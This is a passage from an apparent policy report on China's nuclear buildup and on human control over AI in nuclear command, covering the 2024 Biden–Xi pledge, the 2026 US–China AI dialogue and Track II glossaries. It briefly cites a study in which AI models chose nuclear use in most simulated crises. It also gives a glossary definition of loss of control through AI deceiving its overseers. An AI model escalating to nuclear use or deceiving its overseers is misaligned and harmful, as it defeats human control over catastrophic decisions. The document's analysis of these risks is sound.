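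American officials are reluctant to give China the reassurance it wants. The Pentagon's December 2025 report called China's buildup "historic" and described the American homeland as increasingly vulnerable (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). Chinese strategists think deterrence works because the United States is vulnerable. If the United States tries to escape that vulnerability with better sensors and interceptors, it will confirm the fear that Ding and Jiang describe.

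### More than anyone expected in 2015

Cunningham and Fravel expected China to keep its no-first-use policy and its strategy of retaliation, and to build a somewhat larger force of more survivable missiles. Some of the experts they interviewed thought that 100 or 200 missiles able to strike the United States would be enough. They also thought that if American defenses became very good, China would have to enlarge its arsenal substantially or move toward launch on warning.

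They were right about the policy, because the pledge still stands. China also told the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it keeps its force at the minimum level its security requires, according to Zee News' *7 ठिकानों पर सीक्रेट कंस्ट्रक्शन, चीन में न्यूक्लियर साइट्स का सॉलिड एक्शन* (roughly, "Secret construction at seven sites").

China's arsenal has grown far beyond what the experts foresaw. The country now has about 475 long-range launchers on land, though many of the silos may be empty. It has both enlarged the arsenal and moved toward launch on warning, rather than choosing one, even though American missile defenses are still far from perfect. Either Chinese leaders became much more afraid than their experts were, or something besides fear of a first strike is driving the buildup.

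### Vulnerability or politics

Zhao thinks politics is the main reason for China's nuclear buildup. He writes that American weapons and defenses improved gradually and fairly openly, while China's buildup was sudden. China did not greatly expand its force after 1983, when Ronald Reagan announced a plan for defenses against missiles, or after 2002, when the United States left the treaty that limited such defenses. But China was much poorer in both periods, and Zhao himself notes that Deng Xiaoping told officials to put the economy ahead of the armed forces, which weakens the comparison.

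Zhao adds that the buildup surprised China's own nuclear experts. Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, senior experts, some of them in the military, were still arguing that the deterrent was largely credible. But he also shows that the leadership had stopped listening to most of them, so their surprise is good evidence that they were not kept informed and weaker evidence about what worried Xi.

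In Zhao's account, Xi wants a larger arsenal because he believes it will make the United States respect China and give up trying to contain it. Soon after taking power in 2012, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word earlier leaders rarely used about it. He made it a full military service in 2015 and told it to speed up in 2016. In March 2021, as relations with Washington worsened, he called for faster work on strategic deterrence.

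Zhao finds a precedent in Mao's decision to go ahead with China's first nuclear test in 1964. Waiting until China was closer to having usable weapons would have shortened the time the program was exposed to attack, but Mao thought the bomb's main use was to "scare people". Silos suit that purpose too, since China can build them quickly and foreign satellites can count them.

The government did not act as if it wanted to scare anyone, though. State media passed the silos off as windmills, and officials later denied a significant expansion. Zhao argues that Beijing wanted to deflect criticism while expecting American satellites to reveal the silos. He also argues that a government worried about American technology would have said so and put pressure on Washington. Because his theory can fit both an announcement and a denial, the denial is poor evidence for it.

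The dates support him against one version of the technical explanation. If the important decisions came between 2012 and 2016, as he suggests, they came before Project Maven began in 2017 and before most Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons, so fear of American AI can hardly have started the buildup. That fear may still help to sustain the buildup. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the *New York Times* concluded that it could make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

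The silos are evidence for both sides. Zhao argues that they are a poor answer to missile defense, since China could have invested in missiles that evade interceptors, as Russia did. He accepts that they help against a disarming strike. An attacker might aim two warheads at each of the 320 silos in the northern deserts to be fairly sure of destroying them. That would take 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed, according to El Cronista. Silos don't depend on concealment, so better image analysis doesn't weaken this defense. A Chinese planner who feared that missile trucks were becoming easier to find would have a good reason to build silos.

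Zhao's sources are also more likely to reveal political motives than technical ones. He relies on speeches, party documents, articles by officers and private conversations. Leaders talk about greatness and status in speeches, while a study of how many missiles would survive an American attack would be secret. A technical motive would appear less often in these sources even if it were the stronger one.

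The buildup has other possible explanations. Zhang writes that many in Washington see it as a break with China's old restraint and a sprint toward parity with the United States. He disputes this, pointing to the link between China's force and its main adversary of the day. Zhao finds no support for a goal of parity in the statements of senior Chinese leaders, who speak of an "asymmetric" counterweight. But he thinks the military also wants options for answering a limited American nuclear strike in a war over Taiwan. That would explain accurate regional missiles such as the DF-26, but not several hundred silos for long-range missiles.

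### What evidence would separate the explanations

How China loads its silos will be better evidence of its motives than how many it builds. If it leaves many empty and moves missiles among them, an attacker has to strike them all, which helps the force survive. If it fills them with missiles that carry several warheads each, they become valuable targets, and this makes military sense only if China plans to launch on warning or fire first. A government that cared mostly about impressing foreigners might accept either arrangement.

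China's spending on quieter submarines, decoys, buried cables and reserve command posts is another clue, because these do a lot to help the deterrent survive but add little prestige. If China neglects them while adding missiles, Zhao's explanation becomes more likely.

The pace of growth could also help show why China is building, if American technology and political relations moved in different directions. If relations improve while the United States continues with Golden Dome and AI-assisted tracking, China would probably keep building if it fears a first strike, but slow down if it wants respect or no longer regards the United States as its main adversary. The recent record doesn't settle the question, because the slowdown in warhead production that the Pentagon reported came in 2024, when American AI was advancing quickly and relations were still poor. El Cronista notes that the Pentagon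 gave no reason for the slowdown. A shortage of plutonium would explain it whatever China's motives.

The need to be able to retaliate is still a plausible explanation for an arsenal of 1,000 warheads. Under the assumptions above, if all 1,000 could reach the United States, 25 would get through after a strike that destroyed 95% of them and defenses that stopped half of the rest. Some planners would call that ample, and others would want a margin against better American sensors. The explanation would become much less convincing if the arsenal approached the number of warheads the United States has deployed.

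China's conditions for arms control may be the best test of whether fear of a first strike shapes its arsenal. A government afraid of a first strike should be willing to limit its missiles in exchange for limits on interceptors, sensors or attacks against nuclear forces. Zhao reports that Chinese officials have instead asked Washington to settle the political relationship first, which supports his view. China's refusal to accept any cap is less informative, because a country seeking status would refuse to freeze its forces at a fraction of the American total, and so would a country with a small, vulnerable arsenal.

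## Human control over nuclear weapons: what China has agreed to and how its experts read it

China has refused any cap on its nuclear arsenal. Its one promise about AI and nuclear weapons came in November 2024, when Xi agreed with Biden that people should control the decision to use them. Chinese experts accept this principle but disagree about how much it settles.

### The official record

In December 2021 the Chinese government sent the United Nations a position paper on regulating military AI. In October 2023 it issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, which also covers civilian AI. According to Qi Haotian in the volume by Xiao and colleagues, China argued in both texts that all countries, "especially major powers", should develop and use military AI with prudence and responsibility. He adds that Beijing has repeatedly asked states to keep such systems "safe, reliable, controllable,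 and under human control". This standard applies to military AI in general, and Qi doesn't mention a rule on nuclear weapons in either text.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi made the first specific commitment, affirming the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed "the need to consider carefully the potential risks" of military AI. The commitment isn't binding, and they didn't define "control" or "decision".

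A year later, on 27 November 2025, the government published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-proliferation in the New Era*. Jiang says it was the first such paper with a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI, which he takes as a sign that China will be more active on arms control in those fields. He also reports that Beijing blames the danger more on the unilateralism of certain countries than on the technologies. This view makes China more likely to ask Washington to change its behavior than to propose limits on software.

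### Outside the Western declarations

Britain, France and the United States had already promised more than China did. In a 2022 working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, they pledged, without mentioning AI, to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The United States then tried to put this language into its 2023 Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, but dropped it when seeking other countries' support. Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons worried that requiring human control would make nuclear use look legitimate if a human decided on it, according to the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

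In September 2024, countries including France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States endorsed the Blueprint for Action at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. The blueprint included a point on keeping human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. China did not endorse it and has not joined the American declaration either. But two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on a narrower version of the principle of human control over nuclear decisions.

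China may therefore object less to the principle than to who drafts it and how much it covers. Qi says China wants countries to agree on rules for military AI at the United Nations. Cai Cuihong wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She was writing about AI safety cooperation in general, but her objection also fits a declaration that Washington drafted and then asked others to sign.

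### What "the decision to use" covers

The 2024 wording clearly rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own authority. It is less clear how the wording applies to most of the work leading up to a launch and to everything after the order. The table compares the 2024 and 2022 wordings, reading both literally.

| Use of AI | "The decision to use" (China and the United States, 2024) | "Informing and executing" (Britain, France and the United States, 2022) |
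|---|---|---|
| Software decides to launch | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Software judges whether an alarm is real | Not covered | A person must stay involved |
| Software picks targets and drafts options | Not covered | A person must stay involved |
| Software relays the order to missile crews | Not covered | A person must stay involved |
| An uncrewed vehicle carries the weapon | Unclear | Unclear |
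| Software tracks the other country's submarines | Not covered | Not covered |

The 2024 commitment does not prevent China or the United States from using AI in its warning network. It also would not stop the United States from using AI to look for Chinese missile trucks, the use that Chinese strategists fear most.

Uncrewed vehicles complicate human control because a person could order one to sea with a nuclear weapon on board and leave the route, the timing and the final approach to software. Su and colleagues think no country yet operates an autonomous nuclear weapon, though Russia is reportedly developing one, the Poseidon drone. They suggest banning such weapons before anyone has them. They say the ban might have to cover every autonomous platform able to carry nuclear arms, so that governments can't get around it by relabeling a weapon as conventional.

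Advance orders raise a similar problem. Suppose a leader instructs a computer to launch if it detects 50 incoming warheads, and it launches the next day while he is asleep. He could claim that a person made the decision, but most people would say that nobody controlled the launch. Biden and Xi did not address such orders.

Su and colleagues note that each country also has its own understanding of human control, and may equate it with having a person "in the loop", "on the loop" or something else. A person is in the loop if the system can't go ahead without their approval, and on the loop if it goes ahead unless they stop it. If communications fail before that person can respond, the first arrangement means no launch and the second means a launch.

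China and the United States even define "NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) differently. According to a 2024 study, the term in China refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. The American definition also includes situational awareness, planning and force management. If the two governments agreed on a rule about "AI in NC3", the Americans might think it covered warning satellites and war plans, while the Chinese were thinking of the programs in a command post.

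### Red lines, hidden influence and unauthorized launches

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, treats the 2024 agreement as a foundation. In his chapter of the volume by Xiao and colleagues, he calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and says both countries should also consider its benefits there. He proposes breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios down into steps of deployment and decision-making, looking for the risks in each step, and setting red lines that both governments can accept.

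Sun doesn't name any red lines. Some would be easy to agree on, such as a rule that software may never order a missile crew to fire, since neither government says it wants software to do that. A rule that no alarm may raise the alert level until a person has compared readings from the separate sensors would protect against failures that are much more likely. But it would require China to reveal something about how it confirms an attack, and Sun says that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons will be hard to achieve soon.

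He also advises the two countries to build on principles they already share and not to rush into substantive military dialogue. This is politically sensible, but it makes his plan harder to carry out, because the officers who run the warning centers and communication links know the steps best. Scholars can only list them from public sources.

Sun would extend the agreement to Britain, France and Russia, and then take it to the United Nations. Britain and France would give up little by joining, because they accepted a broader version in 2022. Russia would be harder to persuade. The commander of its strategic missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", a judgment about today's software that does not commit Russia to keeping a human in that decision. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has called it inappropriate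 to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement".

He also wants to apply the principle to non-nuclear weapons that could have a strategic effect, and would have unofficial talks define them. China would have an interest in the definition, since an AI-targeted conventional strike on its launchers could damage its deterrent as much as a nuclear strike.

Qi's concern about AI embedded at many points in the process casts doubt on any list of steps. An assessment of American intentions may reach a Chinese leader from an intelligence office that nobody counts as part of the nuclear system. Jack Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general who once led Project Maven, makes the same argument about the United States in his article for the Arms Control Association. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more networks feed into them or could. He warns that leaders may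 not know that AI has shaped their picture of a crisis. Two governments could therefore agree on red lines for every system on their lists and keep to them, yet still base a nuclear decision on AI output from a system they hadn't listed.

Jiang gives the principle a more political meaning. He writes that its aim is to prevent "other people or machines" from making unauthorized decisions, and so to secure the national leadership's absolute control of nuclear weapons. On this reading, a general who launches without orders violates human control as much as a computer that does so. This interpretation suits a country where one party commission commands the armed forces and keeps most warheads away from their launchers, but it barely addresses the risk of a leader with full authority having bad information.

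Jiang deals with information elsewhere in his proposals. He wants both governments to compare their definitions of human control and identify scenarios in which they could lose it, including interference by third parties and by AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. He recommends testing, parallel systems that keep one failure from bringing down the whole, and ways to switch AI off. One of his reasons is a King's College London study in which, as he reports it, advanced AI models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That result is a good reason not to use chatbots for nuclear advice, but it is much weaker evidence about warning software, which classifies signals and doesn't choose a strategy.

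His most concrete idea is to ban uncrewed platforms from carrying nuclear weapons, first in the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea and other disputed areas, and eventually through a treaty. Inspectors would have trouble telling from outside what a drone was carrying, but a ban limited to a few areas would at least give both navies a reason to report one.

Jiang doubts that a UN resolution would be easy to get, so he suggests that China talk to Pakistan while the United States talks to India, and possibly to North Korea and Israel. Pakistan has endorsed the Seoul blueprint and China has not, so Chinese diplomats would be recommending a principle that Pakistan has already accepted in a broader form than China has.

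### Six minutes and a summary

Suppose a Chinese warning center detects missiles rising from the Pacific. By the time officers reach China's leader, he has six minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles land. AI software has combined the radar and satellite data with intelligence about American forces and written a 200-word summary, which rates an attack on the northern silos "highly probable".

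The leader needs about a minute to read this, which leaves five minutes to ask perhaps five short questions. The officers answering may have read only the same summary. Suppose the software left out that the satellite detected the missiles but the radar did not, and the leader orders a launch without knowing this.

The leader has met the 2024 standard, because a person made the decision, and Jiang's, because that person had the authority. Whether he has met the 2022 standard depends on how the summary reached him. The summary was surely "critical to informing" the decision, so the standard required a person to stay involved in producing it, but an officer who glanced at the text and passed it on could claim to have been involved.

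People write misleading summaries too. A tired staff can leave out the radar reading as easily as a program can, and may need four minutes to write what the software produces in seconds, which would leave the leader two minutes instead of six. This is the best argument for Sun's view that a ban would give up real benefits. But the extra minutes help only if somebody uses them to look at the separate readings. Shanahan expects that nobody will do so under stress, when people tend to trust machines too much, and he warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the analysis.

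A useful standard here would therefore cover the summary as well as the decision. The leader could receive the radar and satellite readings separately, with any disagreement between them noted. An officer who had seen the raw data could stay on the line. Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options, and China could do the same. Each of these measures would take up some of the six minutes, so staffs would have to practice them.

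Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see no first use as a fundamental remedy because it simplifies nuclear command and relieves the time pressure. If China means to retaliate only after a nuclear explosion on its soil, and trusts that enough of its missiles would survive, its leader does not have to decide in six minutes. He can read the summary, doubt it and wait, so a false alarm need not lead to a launch.

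That remedy becomes weaker as China moves toward launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the PLA Rocket Force who held no office at the time, claimed in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy warheads landed. Outsiders can't confirm this claim. If he was right, Chinese leaders could already face something like the six-minute case, although China's no-first-use pledge hasn't changed.

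Neighboring countries can have even less than six minutes to decide. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody can exercise much control in that time, with or without AI. China and the United States are far enough apart to avoid such a choice in most cases, so a promise of human control has more practical value between them.

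### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where they discussed the technology's risks and how to govern it worldwide. The Lima statement followed six months later. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

Trump and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, as the newsletter aisafetychina pointed out in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep "non-state actors" from getting powerful AI models and could begin within four to eight weeks.

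Chinese scholars wanted a wider agenda. Cai's suggested topics included cyberattacks, incident-reporting mechanisms and red lines for AI in nuclear command. Sun repeated his proposals in articles on 11 and 12 May. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects such as joint exercises and shared terminology. All three wrote as scholars, and the Chinese government did not publicly adopt any of their lists.

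The talks moved more slowly than Bessent expected. On 21 September, four months after the summit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had discussed AI during economic and trade consultations. Xi visited Washington later that week, and the presidents agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

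In November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that work in the US–China AI dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that he expected the two countries to share ways to test advanced models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that they would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen.

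Trump and Xi discussed the subject when they met there on 19 November, within the deadline. It is less clear whether the dialogue itself met. Press accounts describe a conversation between the presidents, but no separate session, participant list or published agenda. Asked what the minimum safeguards they had agreed on would involve, Trump said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* (roughly, "Trump reveals what he discussed with Xi Jinping one on one").

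Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the Lima statement, since it would cover a conventional attack on a missile base as well as a nuclear launch. It is also looser, because "involved" is weaker than "control" and Bessent referred to both "any" decisions and "major" actions without defining "major". Automated defenses firing at drones, for example, might or might not count as major.

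China's account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua, the state news agency, said Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi had long endorsed that principle, and his quoted words contain no rule about military operations. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, it is safer to treat it as an American description of the meeting than as a Chinese commitment. American policy may also test Bessent's version soon. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of military AI and drones, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

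Bessent said that the presidents had also discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen, though he didn't connect them with AI. According to a 19 November report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met there and agreed to start a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The report's account of their statement doesn't mention AI. If the AI and nuclear dialogues stay separate, officials who discuss AI may leave warning systems to the nuclear specialists, who may in turn leave software to the AI talks. Jiang had proposed combining the two by making human control a topic in renewed talks on strategic stability.

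## What Chinese participants have said in unofficial dialogues with Americans

Chinese and American scholars and former officials had been privately discussing the military uses of AI for more than four years before officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in May 2024. Diplomats call these private meetings Track II dialogues, and talks between governments Track I. Nobody at a Track II meeting speaks for a government, so a retired Chinese colonel can discuss a hypothetical accidental attack on an American plane without committing Beijing to anything. For the same reason, outsiders can't be sure how much his remarks reveal about Beijing's views.

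### Who attends, who pays and who may be quoted

The AI dialogue with the fullest public record began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) lists 17 named members of the Chinese team, including two retired PLA senior colonels formerly at the National Defense University, a specialist in military law, an engineer who studies how people and computers work together, and Wu Riqiang, who modeled China's chances of retaliating after a first strike. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

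Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, led the American team in recent years. It also included Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. CISS does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, as Xiao and colleagues note. This work gives CISS a reason to stay close to government policy in public, though it doesn't mean a ministry pays for the dialogue.

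Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said at a webinar on 10 January 2025 that the two teams published nothing about it for the first few years, to take the pressure off (Brookings, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, 2025, automated transcript). Neither side has published a transcript of any round. The public record consists of the webinar, signed articles, glossaries and short summaries.

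Other dialogues release more. A separate group of former officials and experts meets off the record to discuss the digital economy, then publishes a list of the delegates and a text that both sides accept. The latest text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), records what the group agreed on but not who argued for what.

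Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that Brookings and CISS shared ideas with governments by inviting official observers and sending summary reports to departments. Xiao Qian is the deputy director of CISS, and Zhu Rongsheng is the scholar who wrote about "hyperwar" in 2021.

Former officials can also brief their old colleagues. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* covered a different dialogue, held in May 2024. The American team met with Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to do so again afterward. One member, a former senior official who asked not to be named, assumed that someone on the Chinese side was collecting intelligence on the Americans at every meeting. He didn't mind, because an intelligence report would get the American arguments to Beijing faster.

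### Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua

The idea came up in July 2019, when Tsinghua held a session on AI at its annual peace forum. Xiao Qian recalled at the webinar that Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Xiao and Zhu credit the project to Fu and to John Allen, the retired American general from whom Zhu borrowed the term "hyperwar". The teams met about twice a year, in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video, and had completed 14 rounds by June 2026.

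Meserole said the organizers worried about an arms race in which American and Chinese officers each rush AI systems into service because they believe the other military doesn't understand how AI fails and will rush out unsafe ones. Before the first rounds, each team therefore wrote memos describing how it thought AI systems go wrong. Meserole thought these were among the project's most useful documents because they showed that experts in both countries understood the dangers, but they don't show what the officers who buy weapons know.

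In the early rounds, the experts discussed how weapons that use AI identify targets, whether they can comply with the laws of war, and how to secure their training data. Because there were few real cases to study, the teams invented scenarios, including some about autonomous weapons, AI systems in space and the deep ocean, and large language models that advise commanders in battle.

Schneider wrote many of the scenarios and kept the countries anonymous, so that neither team had to defend its own military. Later, the experts played games in mixed teams. In one, an AI system made a mistake during a conventional war and the players had to deal with an escalation that neither country wanted. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider said the differences between their proposals revealed a lot about what each side feared most. Neither side has published a list of the proposals.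 Such a list would be some of the best evidence available on Chinese priorities.

The Chinese participants have written in more general terms under their own names. Xiao and Zhu write that scholars in the dialogue thought it extremely important to set rules for AI weapons, especially autonomous ones, and to keep military AI from damaging strategic stability. But the scholars expected the official talks of 2024 to deal mostly with civilian AI, because military AI was too sensitive, and they wanted Track II to cover military AI in the meantime.

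Lu Chuanying, who took part in the games, said at the webinar that AI gives commanders better information very quickly but also creates uncertainties that can lead to escalation. He added that nobody in the games wanted to lose control and that nearly everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop.

During the webinar, an editor from Breaking Defense asked how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI differed. None of the three Chinese panelists took up the question. After an initial silence, Schneider said that the United States had published its policies while "we're still waiting" for public statements from China. This was an overstatement, since China had published position papers on military AI in 2021 and on autonomous weapons in 2022, though neither is a detailed internal rule like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

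The panelists spoke more freely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks. Ryan Hass of Brookings, the moderator, had noticed that the Chinese team doubted it would come soon. Schneider said AGI matters for war because leaders who believe they have it may let it make their largest strategic decisions, whether or not they are right. Lu said that current methods would not lead to AGI, while Xiao said Chinese experts were still arguing fiercely about it. By June 2026, Lu described AGI as a strategic issue that states have to organize for, although he still considered its arrival very uncertain. If Chinese leaders shared his earlier doubts, they would have been less tempted to hand decisions to a machine, but his remarks show only what he thought.

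### When a malfunction looks like an attack

Xiao Qian gives her clearest warning about escalation in her chapter of the 2026 CISS volume, where she writes that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. She argues that the less people direct and understand their AI systems, the harder it will be to tell a fault from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack, and that this uncertainty could make a crisis worse. She is particularly worried about cyber incidents. She wants stronger channels for communicating about major AI incidents, but doesn't say which officials would use them or what they would have to report.

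Participants in the Thailand dialogue had come to a similar worry through role-play. In one exercise, a weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" hit the other country's plane and killed the pilot because an algorithm made a mistake. According to the anonymous American, the players quickly saw that neither China nor the United States would believe the other's claim of an accident. He called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had come to discuss broad principles. The article quotes no Chinese participant, so this is only an American's account of what they learned.

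Suppose a Chinese drone shoots down an American patrol plane because its software mistook the plane for a missile, and Beijing truthfully says so. Any evidence the Chinese military produces after the accident will look suspicious, since a government that had ordered the attack would produce the same evidence. Records from before the accident are more persuasive, such as test results Beijing had already shared or a history of grounding drones after smaller faults.

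The American team in Thailand wanted to finish a set of testing standards along these lines. The standards included rules for investigating an accident, so that the other country could trust the investigators to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed it. The American conceded that neither government would let the other lead the investigation, so the standards would work only if each side trusted the other's investigators. Even then, a government could stage an attack that resembled a known fault.

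Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, writes that a convincing fake video takes minutes to produce, while checking it properly takes days or weeks. When two governments distrust each other, officials assume the worst about anything unclear. For political crises that start with a fake video, she suggests adding an arrangement to the existing crisis channels that would give the two governments a few hours to consult before responding in public. She also wants technical standards that let each country read the source labels on the other's AI-generated images.

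Her model is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which leaders first used in the 1967 war and again in 1971 and 1973. It settled no major dispute, she writes, but more than once it gave leaders a few hours of breathing room. A few hours would be enough to check whether a speech was forged, but too long when drones are already shooting or a leader has only minutes to judge a missile warning. Qi Haotian's proposed form for reporting AI anomalies would suit those cases better, if officers filled it in fast enough.

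### Two glossaries for one set of words

The two teams repeatedly found that they understood the same terms differently. Jack Shanahan, who joined the Thailand dialogue around 2020, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had misunderstood each other about lethal autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. Brookings and CISS set up a working group on terms, which first met by video on 10 August 2023, according to CISS. The next month, the group was planning a joint glossary and comparing 25 entries that appeared on both sides' lists (CISS 2023).

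The American and Chinese teams published separate glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American team's definitions, none of which is official, according to the team. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) contains the Chinese team's definitions. Xiao and Zhu had written that the teams reached "consensus on 25 terms". It is safer to read this as agreement on which terms to define, since Brookings explained that the teams were comparing their governments' definitions, not looking for a shared one.

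Dong Ting defended this approach. China Daily quoted her as saying, "It's about understanding why we define things differently." The table gives four of the entries in plain words.

| Term | Chinese team | American team |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | "Unacceptable" if it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human prediction; "acceptable" if it stays under human control | Any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action |
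| Meaningful human control | A scholars' term, not an official military one; people confirm at key points, such as before a strike | People decide knowingly, with enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, using tested weapons they are trained for |
| Transparency | People can understand how the system works, but without harm to national interests | How much information people can get about the system |
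| Loss of control | A person or machine stops following the rules or human wishes, or people can no longer manage a system | People can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or improves itself |

A drone boat that picks its own targets and sinks them, but that its crew can recall, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It falls outside the "unacceptable" class in the Chinese glossary because the crew can stop it. A government could therefore keep almost any autonomous weapon out of that class by adding a recall signal. The Chinese definition also leaves unclear what happens if the enemy jams the signal during a battle.

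The Chinese team, quoting a 2022 government paper, also treats autonomy as harmless from a humanitarian point of view if it plays no part in the killing itself, as in a drone that gathers intelligence. This makes sense in a discussion of civilian deaths. But Chinese nuclear strategists fear unarmed drones that find missile trucks or follow missile submarines, and a ban that used the Chinese definition would not cover them.

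The two definitions of meaningful human control also differ on an operator who approves a machine's target in a few seconds. He has confirmed the target before the strike, which seems to satisfy the Chinese definition, but he wouldn't meet the American one if he didn't have enough information to judge the target. Operators of Israel's Lavender system described a situation close to this. The American definition comes from two scholars, so it isn't official policy either.

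The teams turned to AI risks in 2025. At the twelfth round, in Munich on 13–14 February, they exchanged 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In January 2026 they added loss of control. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term as applied to AI, so the CISS team defined it as the opposite of control. CISS counts people as well as machines among the things that can go out of control, which fits Jiang's view that human control is also meant to stop unauthorized people from using nuclear weapons.

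The American team defines strategic stability as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational reason to start using military force against the other. Unlike Li Bin's definition, this covers any military attack, not just a nuclear one, but leaves out arms races. If American tracking of missile trucks improved and China responded by building 300 more warheads, stability would be unharmed under the team's definition as long as neither country had gained a reason to attack, but arms-race stability would have suffered under Li's.

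### An article with four signatures

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* is a joint article by two people associated with each team. Sisson, a member of the American delegation, wrote the main part, and Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian replied in separately signed sections. An idea in one section doesn't commit the other authors, so an American proposal in the article isn't evidence that the Chinese authors accepted it.

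Sisson divides an AI crisis into four phases. First, a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system dangerously starts the crisis. The system then acts, the action has effects, and governments respond, possibly with more AI systems that can also fail. Governments can try to prevent the first phase or limit the damage in the later ones.

Governments can't prevent every crisis at once, so Sisson compares three ways of choosing what to tackle first. They could multiply the probability of each crisis by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. They could count the scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis, but they won't think of them all. Or they could start with the systems closest to entering service and update the list as the technology changes. She finds no reason to think any one of these would work best. Sun prefers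 to start with the mature systems and keep watching the others.

It is also hard to agree on how serious a risk is. In the American glossary, a risk is catastrophic if the event would permanently harm at least a fifth of a country's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable land unusable. A fifth of China's population is about 280 million people, so a nuclear explosion that destroyed Shanghai, a city of about 25 million, would fall far short of that threshold. A list that put catastrophic risks first would need a lower threshold to help prevent a limited nuclear war.

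Kahl's section has the most specific proposals. He suggests that the two countries

- agree on categories for AI failures and incidents;
- exchange their principles for testing military AI, without exchanging code;
- tell each other about exercises that involve AI, such as drone swarms;
- require a person to authorize any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime;
- promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications.

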